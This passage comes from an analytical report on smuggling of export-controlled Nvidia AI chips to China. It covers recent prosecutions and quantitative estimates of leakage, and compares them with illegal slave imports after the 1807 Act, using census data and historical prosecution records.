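In their March announcement, prosecutors said Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and that "massive quantities" had gone to China. Reports often give this purchase total as the amount smuggled, and reports of the later indictment describe a scheme to divert more than $2.5 billion. In March, prosecutors gave a dollar figure for servers reaching China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly arrived, equal to a fifth of Company-1's two-year purchases in about three weeks.

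### Dummy servers and serial-number stickers

Super Micro's compliance team, which checks that sales obey export law, became suspicious as Company-1's orders grew, so it put holds on shipments and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to have the holds lifted, and Chang arranged for an auditor the indictment describes as "friendly".

Company-1 would have needed large data centres to run the servers it had bought, so Chang allegedly helped to produce false leases for the space. For the audits, the defendants staged thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of Super Micro's machines, where Company-1 claimed to store the real ones. In August 2025 the compliance team counted 2,107 servers, which prosecutors say were dummies.

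Some of the same dummies were allegedly used again in December 2025, when the Commerce Department came to carry out an end-use check, an inspection by US officials of where exported goods are and who is using them. On 18 December, the day before the visit, Sun and another broker unboxed dummies, used a hair dryer to peel off labels and serial-number stickers, attached others, and packed the dummies in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors also allege that Sun answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

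Fake hardware with the right sticker can pass an inspection in which officials count boxes and read serial numbers, but it would fail as soon as someone switched it on.

The film is strong evidence that the staging took place, and Sun has since pleaded guilty. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which blames "three rogue individuals" for getting round its compliance process. The indictment partly supports this account, because the compliance team noticed the orders and stopped shipments. But one of the three was a founder and director, and the staff who had to question his sales were junior to him.

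### What prosecutors allege about Megaspeed

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors replaced the March indictment with a wider superseding indictment. It adds a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, and alleges that the defendants diverted servers for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that rents out computing power over the internet, and for Megaspeed's customers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment* (2026). Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, reported that the indictment appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling.

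Shao allegedly paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers and organised their shipment to China. He owns several companies, one of which develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems. Attorney General Todd Blanche said Shao used his companies "as a front" to hide who the orders were for, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

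In late February 2025 Super Micro stopped dealing with Megaspeed. The fullest account of what the defendants allegedly did next is *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), published by Inquisitr, a news site that writes its stories with AI tools, so its details need some caution. According to the article, Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed was not a customer because it could not pass Super Micro's checks. Liaw then asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Shao, and wrote in a text message that Megaspeed was the real buyer. If that is right, the defendants responded to the hold on Megaspeed by ordering through another company.

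Liaw also pressed compliance staff to "speed up their compliance review" after they had raised concerns, according to *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026), an Associated Press story in Gulf News. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. In July Liaw allegedly told Shao that Super Micro was starting to take orders for a new allocation of servers, and asked him to order 256 quickly.

Prosecutors allege in the indictment that Megaspeed "purports to provide legitimate cloud computing services" while helping to divert Nvidia's technology to China, but they have not charged it. Megaspeed said in November that it conducts "legitimate and lawful business" and has procedures for obeying the export controls, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Megaspeed is probably not Company-1, because Company-1 was still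 receiving servers months after Super Micro cut Megaspeed off.

A real cloud business is much better cover than a property firm with no sales. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks through public records, reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. It cites press reports that this made Megaspeed the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. C4ADS traced Megaspeed's ownership through a web of companies and concluded that the ultimate owners may have ties to China.

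Ownership matters because the controls can depend on where a company's parent is based, and a chain of holding companies can hide that from the seller. But C4ADS did not show that the $4.6 billion of hardware went to China. A cloud company could lawfully import such servers into Singapore and keep them there. The figure therefore measures how much hardware went to a buyer with unclear owners, and adding it to a total for smuggling would be a mistake.

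### New labels in American warehouses

In the Super Micro case, the alleged repacking took place abroad. In Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation led from Houston, smugglers disguised the chips before they left the United States.

Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They falsified the shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China funded the scheme.

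The $160 million includes attempted exports, so less than that left the country. The government says it seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

Prosecutors have also charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. According to the charges, straw buyers, people who buy in their own name for somebody else, told sellers that the chips were for American customers or for countries that needed no licence. The chips went to several American warehouses, where Gong's workers replaced the Nvidia labels with ones that named SANDKYAN, a company that does not exist. The export papers then described the chips as generic computer parts.

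Super Micro's servers allegedly left the country correctly described but with a false buyer. In Gatekeeper, the smugglers also disguised the chips, so even a truthful destination would not have prompted an officer to ask for a licence.

Yuan ran the American subsidiary of a large Chinese IT company. He allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics company, and agreed to tell them not to say the goods were going to China. After federal officers detained some equipment, he allegedly led discussions about what story his company could tell to get it back.

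### False papers in Taiwan

Most of the world's advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, and a server can be diverted there without entering the United States. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung indicted senior managers from Taiwanese firms and the Taiwan branches of international companies for selling servers with advanced Nvidia chips to buyers in China, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). One of the accused worked for Nvidia's Taiwan operation and two for Super Micro.

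A group charged in Taiwan allegedly produced papers stating that 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips would stay there. *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026) reports that 74 reached their buyers through Indonesia, Japan, Hong Kong and mainland China. Taiwanese customs stopped the other 56, which the exporters had declared as bound for Japan. Eight defendants face charges of forgery and breach of trust. Reports that count nine include a person whom prosecutors accuse of siphoning money from a distributor.

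Prosecutors estimate that reselling the 74 servers earned more than $21.2 million in illicit profit, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Prosecutors Charge Eight Over Alleged Diversion of 130 Servers* (2026). That is about $286,000 a server, which helps explain why employees of the companies that make and sell them might take part.

Customs officers stopped 43% of the servers in this scheme. This rate cannot be applied to smuggling as a whole, because the authorities discovered this scheme, and in undiscovered schemes every server would have got through.

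### Small shipments and buyers in China

C4ADS looked for diverted chips in trade data and Chinese government records, and found far smaller quantities than the prosecutors allege. In the trade data, it identified 50 shipments between 2023 and 2025 that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, an average of roughly $268,000 per shipment.

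It found in the Chinese records that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of larger contracts worth millions of dollars, and the sellers were companies without credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

Together these purchases and shipments total about $15 million, around 3% of what the Super Micro defendants allegedly sent to China in three weeks. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the traffic. It counted only chips that the documents named, and it searched only about six months of government records. A seller who described a server as generic computer parts, as the Gatekeeper defendants allegedly did, would not appear in its data.

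The university purchases show how openly smuggled chips can change hands once they are in China. The American licence requirement for resales is not Chinese law, and dealing in the chips is not a crime in China, so a public university could put the purchase in a contract that ended up in government records. Burnham notes that the Chinese government has pushed companies to use domestic components, but a buyer who ignores that pressure does not face the prosecution that an American exporter does.

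American investigators therefore lose track of a chip once it enters China. Nobody there has a legal duty to report the sale, and the dealer has no reason to hide it from the local police.

### Nvidia's account of diversion

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, repeatedly denied that China was getting the company's most advanced chips. He said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and on another occasion dismissed such reports as "tall tales". That June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sale list, about a year after the Commerce Department had begun to investigate Megaspeed.

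His position changed when Congress questioned him in December 2026. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reported that after more than 11 hours with House investigators, he admitted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. He said Nvidia had not known. A Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to the company, which would show what officials had told it.

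Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, opened the hearing by listing "chip smuggling, third country intermediaries, and remote access workarounds" as ways around the controls (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang told Scott he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said Nvidia had complied with the export controls and was strengthening its safeguards.

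Huang also said under oath that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because the chips probably leaked from its "customer's customer's customer". His description fits the Super Micro case quite well. Nvidia supplied Super Micro, which sold to Company-1, which allegedly supplied Chinese buyers through brokers. It fits Megaspeed less well, since Nvidia had sold to that company directly. One of the people accused in Taiwan was an Nvidia employee.

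He told the senators that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, but promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter. The superseding indictment followed five days later. Nvidia says it is cooperating with the government, and it has delayed its quarterly report while it examines possible export-control violations. The indictment does not accuse Nvidia or Huang of taking part, and Blanche has said the Justice Department has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

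### How the routes compare with Florida and Texas

Like the chip smugglers, the slave smugglers whom customs collectors faced at Savannah and New Orleans used third countries and had help from people in positions of trust. David Mitchell allegedly sheltered smuggled Africans at a federal agency, and Liaw allegedly pressured his own company's compliance staff. In both cases, the final sale took place in a market where the authorities did not treat buying as a crime. The 1807 Act did set a fine for knowingly buying a smuggled captive, but China has no equivalent for chips.

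Smugglers also changed routes when one closed. The Laffites moved to Galveston after the raid on Barataria, and the Super Micro defendants allegedly turned to a Japanese company when Megaspeed could no longer buy. The licence rule of November 2026 could shift smuggling to other routes, because the five countries it covers do not include Japan, Vietnam or India, which also appear in the prosecutions and C4ADS's trade data.

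Today's transit countries, however, have working customs services and courts, and Taiwan has used both. None resembles Amelia Island, where the man who ran the port profited from the smuggling and American officials had nobody to ask for help. The United States depends on these countries' cooperation but does not have to send the navy to get it.

A privateer captured the people he smuggled and left few records, whereas a diverted chip usually begins with a sale that looks lawful, by a company that keeps invoices and serial numbers. Investigators can trace the chip forward from those records, sometimes years later, and use any false documents as evidence.

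Those documents conceal chip smuggling as swamps and inlets once concealed the smuggling of captives. Customs collectors on the Gulf coast missed landings they could not see. A customs officer today may have a crate of diverted servers in front of him and let it through because the purchase order, the lease and the declared destination all agree. More boats would have helped the collectors, but today's officer needs someone to check that the buyer is real and, later, to switch on the machines.

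The 1807 Act had one comparable weak point, the sworn lists for coastal voyages. But on the Florida and Texas routes, paperwork mattered most at the end, when the Bowie brothers sought a marshal's bill of sale. A dealer in China does not need such a document, since American export law does not affect who owns a chip there.

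## How much got through

Leakage is the amount that gets past a ban, measured in people for the 1807 Act and in H100-equivalents (H100e) of computing capacity for the chip controls. The leakage rate is leakage divided by the amount that would have crossed in the same period without the ban, so it measures enforcement. The share of stock is leakage divided by all the enslaved people or computing capacity in the destination, so it measures how far the destination depends on smugglers. A better-enforced ban can have a higher share of stock, as two hypothetical bans show.

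| | Ban A | Ban B |
|---|---|---|
| Would have crossed without the ban | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Leakage | 500 | 200 |
| Leakage rate | 50% | 20% |
| Held at the destination from other sources | 9,500 | 100 |
| Share of stock | 5% | 67% |

The United States in 1808 was more like the destination in ban A, because slaveholders already held more than a million people and that number was growing through births. China is more like the destination in ban B, because it makes far fewer advanced chips than its companies want.

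### Estimates of illegal slave imports

The highest annual figures come from Congress. According to the abolitionist William Jay, who collected such statements in 1844, Henry Middleton of South Carolina said in an 1819 debate that he believed smugglers were bringing in 13,000 Africans a year, and a colleague named Wright said 15,000. Neither man was reporting a count. Both figures exceed the legal traffic at Charleston from 1804 to 1807, which averaged about 9,800 people a year in the customs returns.

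W. E. B. Du Bois, in *The Suppression of the African Slave-Trade* (1896), concluded from officials' letters, congressional papers and newspapers that the 1807 Act "came very near being a dead letter". He had many examples but no way to calculate a total from them, and many came from people with an interest in the number. He quoted a report that Senator Stephen Douglas believed more than 15,000 Africans had arrived in a single year in the late 1850s, when Southern radicals were campaigning to reopen the trade. A total of 270,000 for 1808 to 1860, attributed to the historian U. B. Phillips, depends on the same kind of testimony.

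Later historians based their estimates on ships and populations. Philip Curtin, in *The Atlantic Slave Trade: A Census* (1969), allowed for about 1,000 illegal arrivals a year. The Voyages database counts documented voyages and adds an allowance for missing ones. Its estimate of people landed directly from Africa after 1825 is only a few hundred. That is roughly the number landed by two known ships, the *Wanderer* (about 400 people in Georgia in 1858) and the *Clotilda* (about 110 at Mobile in 1860). The legal historian Paul Finkelman allowed for more undocumented landings and judged that fewer than 10,000 people may have come from Africa between 1825 and 1850.

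| Estimate | Period | Total | Per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middleton and Wright | 1819 | – | 13,000 to 15,000 | Opinion in debate |
| Phillips | 1808–1860 | 270,000 | about 5,100 | Reports from the time |
| Curtin | 1808–1861 | 54,000 | 1,000 | A rough allowance |
| Head | 1810–1820 | 5,300 to 5,700 | about 500 | Recorded privateer cases, scaled up for other smugglers |
| Finkelman | 1825–1850 | under 10,000 | under 400 | Historian's judgement; arrivals from Africa only |
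| SlaveVoyages | 1826–1866 | a few hundred | about a dozen | Ship records; direct voyages only |

The figures in the Head row are Head's 30 cases, with about 4,000 people, divided by the 70 to 75% share of the traffic that he attributes to privateers.

In *Freebooters and Smugglers* (2007), Ernest Obadele-Starks rejects the low totals other recent historians accept and argues that smugglers brought in hundreds of thousands of people. The argument for a high figure is that many landings went unrecorded. Someone who ferried twenty people from Cuba to an empty inlet left no port record, and the planter who bought them had good reason to keep quiet. The ship database covers ocean crossings well and small boats in the Gulf of Mexico badly. But even if the landings went unrecorded, slaveholders would have had trouble hiding tens of thousands of extra people from every later census.

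### What the census allows

Federal officials counted the enslaved population every ten years for reasons unrelated to smuggling. The totals set an upper limit on how much smuggling there could have been.

| Census | Enslaved people | Growth since the last census | Males in excess of females |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1810 | 1.19 million | 33% | – |
| 1820 | 1.54 million | 29% | 38,000 |
| 1830 | 2.01 million | 31% | 16,600 |
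| 1840 | 2.49 million | 24% | 5,600 |
| 1850 | 3.20 million | 29% | 800 |
| 1860 | 3.95 million | 23% | 11,500 |

Population growth is the simplest test of these estimates. Between 1810 and 1820 the enslaved population rose by about 347,000. If smugglers had brought in 15,000 people a year, they would account for 150,000 of that increase, leaving natural growth (births minus deaths) of only 16.5%. In the 1820s, when most historians think smuggling had fallen, the population grew by almost 30%, even excluding newly acquired Florida. Nobody has explained why natural growth would nearly double from one decade to the next, so the congressmen's figures cannot describe the 1810s as a whole. Phillips's average of 5,100 a year passes this test, because it leaves natural growth of about 25%.

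The sex ratio of the enslaved population is stronger evidence against Phillips's estimate. About two in three captives on Atlantic slave ships in this period were male, so smuggling 5,100 people a year would have added about 17,000 more males than females each decade. Instead, the surplus of males shrank from 38,000 in 1820 to fewer than 1,000 in 1850, as the mostly male arrivals of the legal trade grew old and died. It rose again in the 1850s, which is consistent with some smuggling then.

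Birthplace gives the most direct evidence. The 1850 and 1860 schedules of enslaved people did not record it, but in 1870 census takers asked everyone, and they found 2,657 people nationwide who were born in Africa, including white people. If 51,000 captives had arrived in the 1850s alone and half had died by 1870, the census should have found around 25,000. Census takers missed many freed people that year, and some Africans may have given, or been recorded with, an American birthplace. But for Phillips's figure to be right, the census would have had to miss or misrecord nine in ten of the survivors.

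These tests can only set an upper limit on the inflow. An inflow of 1,000 a year is less than 0.1% of the population of 1810, and no census of the time could have detected it. Curtin's estimate of 1,000 and Finkelman's of 400 both fit the census returns equally well.

### A leakage rate for the 1807 Act

A first estimate of the leakage rate compares arrivals before and after the ban. Between 40,000 and 50,000 captives landed at Charleston from the end of 1803 to 1807, or 10,000 to 12,500 a year. Finkelman's figure for the period after the ban comes to less than 400 a year. That gives a leakage rate of 3 to 4%, which would make the 1807 Act one of the more effective trade bans on record.

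That overstates the ban's effect. Merchants and planters in Charleston knew that Congress could close the trade in 1808, so they bought ahead, and imports in the last legal years were higher than ordinary demand. How much they bought early is unknown, but if it was half, ordinary imports were 5,000 to 6,250 people a year. Finkelman's figure also covers only people smuggled from Africa, while many smugglers bought captives in Cuba or took them from ships bound there. Kelley and Lovejoy estimate that about 1,000 people were landed in Texas in the 1830s. Spread over Finkelman's period, that adds only 40 a year, but Texas was one of several routes. Doubling the total is a generous allowance for the others.

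| Version | Illegal arrivals a year | Arrivals a year without the ban | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 400 | 10,000 to 12,500 | 3 to 4% |
| Half of Charleston's arrivals bought early | 400 | 5,000 to 6,250 | 6 to 8% |
| Also doubled for Cuba and Texas | 800 | 5,000 to 6,250 | 13 to 16% |

One correction could instead lower the rate. Cotton output quadrupled between 1810 and 1830, so an open trade might have brought in far more people in Finkelman's period than at Charleston in 1807. Planters in Cuba and Brazil kept importing captives on a large scale.

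Finkelman's period also starts after the privateers had gone. Head's cases imply about 500 arrivals a year in the 1810s, but only if nearly every privateer's landing was recorded. If officers and courts recorded one landing in four, the true figure would be closer to 2,000 and the leakage rate between 15 and 40%. The census does not rule that out. The estimated leakage rate for the worst decade of enforcement therefore depends mostly on a detection rate that nobody has measured, and estimates of chip smuggling have the same weakness.

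### Epoch AI's estimate for chips

The most detailed public estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. It puts the computing capacity smuggled into China through the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. The estimate covers only chips physically inside China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

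Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. The first uses indictments and investigative journalism to estimate how many chips were diverted from legitimate supply chains, then adds an allowance for undiscovered schemes. The second estimates how many chips grey-market dealers sell in China. Every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful channel and reach a buyer, so the two totals should roughly agree. Both estimates come from Monte Carlo simulations, which draw a random value for each uncertain input many thousands of times to produce a distribution of results.

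Epoch AI listed twelve alleged diversion cases from 2024 and 2025, involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Super Micro scheme accounts for about 141,000 H100e and the chips missing from Megaspeed's data centres for about 111,000, together 89% of the total. The smallest case involves a college student with six chips.

Epoch AI assumed that the reporting is about 80% accurate and that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of the traffic. With those middle values, the sum is

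282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 900,000 H100e.

The simulation's median for this route is only 530,000, because Epoch AI did not take the 282,000 at face value. Prosecutors have not said how much of the $2.5 billion in Super Micro servers reached China, so the model draws a value between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. For Megaspeed, it draws a value between zero and 50,000 chips. At the midpoints of these ranges, the two cases fall to about 106,000 and 56,000 H100e, the total falls to about 191,000, and the same calculation gives about 610,000. Further doubts about individual cases could explain the remaining gap. So could the skewed distributions, since multiplying their medians does not generally give the median of their product.

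The detection rate matters far more than any of this.

| Assumed detection rate | 282,000 × 0.8 ÷ detection rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2,256,000 H100e |
| 25% | 902,000 H100e |
| 60% | 376,000 H100e |
| 80% | 282,000 H100e |

If the detection rate is 80%, the two adjustments cancel out and the estimate equals the sum of the allegations, while at 10% it is eight times as large. Epoch AI gives a range of 10 to 80% in its main text and 10 to 60% in a note, and acknowledges that the evidence cannot settle which rate is right. It based its middle value partly on studies of other hidden offences, which found that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It expects smuggled chips to be easier to detect than drugs, because catching a repeat offender also exposes past shipments.

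That argument is reasonable, but it applies best to large, repeated schemes, which also leave the most records. Dividing by 0.25 assumes that undetected traffic is three times as large as detected traffic. Since two schemes account for nearly all the detected traffic, the undetected traffic would have to come from several more schemes of that size or from thousands of small dealers.

Evidence from resellers gives some support to the second possibility. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors, and the *New York Times* nearly 100 shops, claiming to sell the chips. Epoch AI multiplied a range of 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 by a range of 204 to 12,000 chips sold per vendor per year. The midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale, about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips each, give about 118,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers,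 which raises the 2024 total to about 144,000. For the months in 2025 when the H20 was banned, it allowed for bigger dealers because the *Financial Times* had reported one that sold almost $400 million worth of chips.

The resale estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI gave it less weight than the diversion estimate, yet the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale estimate. Averaging two distributions with long upper tails raises the median, so part of the 660,000 comes from how Epoch AI combined the estimates.

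### Other estimates, older and newer

Epoch AI's method draws heavily on *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS modelled shell companies that re-export small orders and real cloud companies that buy in bulk and send part of their purchases to China. Its median estimate for 2024 was 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from about 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS also found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. It called the listing data patchy and probably unreliable, and two dealers could have advertised the same servers.

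*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that 452,000 H100 equivalents were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, with a range of 193,500 to 1.3 million. The total combines the CNAS figure for 2024 with the article's own simulation for 2025. The Super Micro indictment raised the median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
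|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | about 140,000 | taken from CNAS | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, total through 2025 | – | 452,000 | 660,000 |

The estimates are closer in number of chips than in computing capacity. Epoch AI assumed that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, Nvidia's generation after the H100, while ChinaTalk assumed a smaller share. One Blackwell chip, the B200, has about 2.5 times the H100's capacity. The agreement on chip numbers is also weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS number and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model. All three use many of the same news reports, so an error in those reports would affect all three estimates.

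ChinaTalk estimates that China had bought 460,000 H100e legally and made 904,000 at home. With Epoch AI's middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e added, smuggled chips make up 33% of the computing capacity inside China, or 18% to 54% across Epoch AI's range. Including the 1.03 million H100e that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies use remotely lowers the middle figure to 22%.

Newer claims are mostly higher. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip supply chain, finds that more processors leave the factories than data centres outside China report receiving. From that gap, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted this to as many as 1.5 million chips, which assumes one kilowatt each. The number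 would be lower if the estimate covers whole servers, because they need more power per chip. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts and the B200 version about 14, so 1.5 gigawatts would supply roughly 1.2 million H100s or 840,000 B200s. Their computing capacity would be between 1.2 and 2.1 million H100e, near or above the top of Epoch AI's range. The 1.5-gigawatt estimate dates from late 2026, so it probably includes chips that arrived after Epoch AI's count ended. SemiAnalysis sells the underlying data to subscribers, and outsiders cannot easily check it.

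Later news about Megaspeed and one of its executives could lower or raise these estimates. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia could find only 86,000 of at least 136,000 chips that Megaspeed had imported. Epoch AI's figure of 50,000 comes from that gap. Nvidia later said that after visiting more warehouses it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. Removing Megaspeed from the simple sum lowers it from 900,000 to about 550,000 H100e, though prosecutors have since alleged that servers were diverted for the company. Grunewald, a co-author of the CNAS estimate, also cites a report in *The Information*, based on two people who know the executive, that she helped to arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. If they are right, the shipments she helped to arrange exceed the 157,000 chips in all of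 Epoch AI's cases. A detection rate of 25% could still be right, because it implies about 470,000 undiscovered chips, roughly twice what she is said to have helped ship.

### A leakage rate for chips

None of these studies estimates how much China would have bought without the controls, so calculating a leakage rate means assuming a figure. Epoch AI's 3% implies a world stock of about 22 million H100e. Nvidia used to earn 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue in China. If Chinese buyers had taken a fifth of the world's capacity, they would have bought 4.4 million H100e, and the 660,000 smuggled would be a leakage rate of 15%. Epoch AI's range gives rates from 7 to 36%. A fifth may be too high, because the world total includes processors that companies such as Google design and mostly keep for themselves. If the share were a tenth, the 15% would double to 30%.

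After 1825, American officers stopped 13 to 16% of the trade banned by the 1807 Act, by the corrected estimate, so the two bans may have stopped similar proportions. The smuggled share of the total stock, however, differs about a hundredfold. Finkelman's 10,000 smuggled people were 0.3% of those enslaved in the United States in 1850, even before allowing for deaths, while smuggled chips were a third of the stock in China. Comparing only these shares would suggest that the chip controls had failed and the 1807 Act had worked, even if officers stopped a similar proportion of each trade.

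### What would serve as a census for chips

The census was useful because it counted the whole population at the destination, for other reasons, after the smugglers had finished. The closest equivalent for chips may be Chinese customs statistics, since importers there have little reason to disguise what they bring in. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per H100e in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a C4ADS study that looked for individual shipments in trade data, could document only $13.4 million, on routes that included Malaysia.

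Nanos and colleagues found a wider gap for Taiwan, where China reports 75 times as much server trade from the island as Taiwan reports sending. Much of the gap is innocent, because Chinese officials record where a server was made while Taiwanese officials record where it went first. The category also includes ordinary servers that need no licence. Prices are better evidence of smuggling, because servers from Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, and few machines other than AI servers are that expensive.

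A national total for China's AI computing capacity would allow an estimate of smuggling by subtraction, like the one based on natural growth. A reader of ChinaTalk pointed to a speech on a Chinese government website that put the country's capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that means 16-bit operations, the usual unit in such statistics, it equals about 1.6 million H100e. Subtracting ChinaTalk's figures for legal purchases and domestic chips leaves 240,000, a little below the bottom of Epoch AI's range. But ChinaTalk's estimate of domestic production ranges from 560,000 to 1.1 million, so the remainder could be anywhere from 50,000 to 590,000, and officials may not have counted smuggled chips.

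Published AI models also contain evidence of the chips used to train them, because training starts from random numbers and traces of those numbers survive in the finished model. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* searched for the hardware that would reproduce those traces. Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips, while the same companies' earlier models matched the previous generation. This is good evidence that the companies had access to chips that Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. It doesn't show how many chips they had or whether any were smuggled, since a Blackwell rented in Malaysia would leave the same trace.

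Comparing a buyer's purchases with the electricity available to run them can expose a false buyer. Grunewald notes that the Bangkok firm reported to have received $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts to run them, while all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred.

The closest equivalent to a census would be a check on the location of every chip sold outside China. Nvidia knows how many it has made, and software could verify roughly where each one is. CNAS proposed that BIS make such verification a condition of some export licences, and *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes growing interest among American policymakers. Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed was a manual version for one customer, and 50,000 chips were missing. Chips that a check fails to locate may be in China, but they may also be broken, switched off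 or in a warehouse nobody has visited. Their number would therefore be an upper limit on smuggling, as the census returns were for illegal slave imports.

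## Prosecutions, juries and penalties

A smuggler weighs what he can earn against the risk of losing his goods, money or freedom. By 1820 Congress had raised the maximum penalty for smuggling slaves to death by hanging, but prosecutors and juries seldom made a smuggler suffer it. The chip controls also carry long maximum sentences, and the first prosecutions have progressed far enough to compare with the older record.

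### How Congress rewrote the penalties

In April 1818 Congress replaced most of the penalties in the 1807 Act, raising some and lowering others. The penalty for fitting out a ship for the import trade changed from $20,000 to a fine of $1,000 to $5,000 and 3–7 years in prison. The prison term for importers fell from 5–10 years to 3–7 years. The penalty for knowingly buying or selling a smuggled captive rose from $800 to $1,000 per captive. Informers could still claim half of the fines and forfeitures.

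The larger change shifted the burden of proof to the defendant. Anyone accused of bringing in, buying or holding a captive now had to show that the person had entered the country lawfully, or at least five years before the prosecution began. If he could not, the court was to find him guilty. On paper this solved the prosecutor's hardest problem, proving where someone on a plantation had come from. But the prosecutor still had to find the captive and persuade a jury, and a planter who kept a smuggled person out of sight for five years was safe. The captives knew best when they had arrived, but Southern courts did not let them testify against white defendants.

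In May 1820 Congress made slave trading piracy, punishable by death. The law covered American citizens serving on any slave ship, and people of any nationality serving on one that Americans owned or sailed. They were guilty if they seized Africans abroad, took them on board to enslave them, held them there or landed them for sale. The offence applied only to a ship's company, so an investor who stayed on shore could not be hanged for it. To convict a sailor, the prosecutor had to prove that he was American or that Americans owned or sailed the ship, and defendants contested both.

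A penalty as severe as death could also make convictions harder to get. In 1860 Senator Henry Wilson of Massachusetts, an opponent of slavery, proposed replacing it with life imprisonment, which would have made juries more willing to convict.

### Whom the government prosecuted

The main record of these cases is Warren Howard's *American Slavers and the Federal Law* (1963), which covers 1837 to 1862. His list of prosecutions names 207 people charged between 1839 and 1862, not counting the crew of the ship *Bonita*, whose number is unknown.

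| Role | People prosecuted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Seamen | 92 | 44% |
| Captains | 44 | 21% |
| Owners and agents | 28 | 14% |
| Mates | 20 | 10% |
| Buyers | 12 | 6% |
| Charterers | 6 | 3% |
| Supercargoes, who managed the cargo | 5 | 2% |

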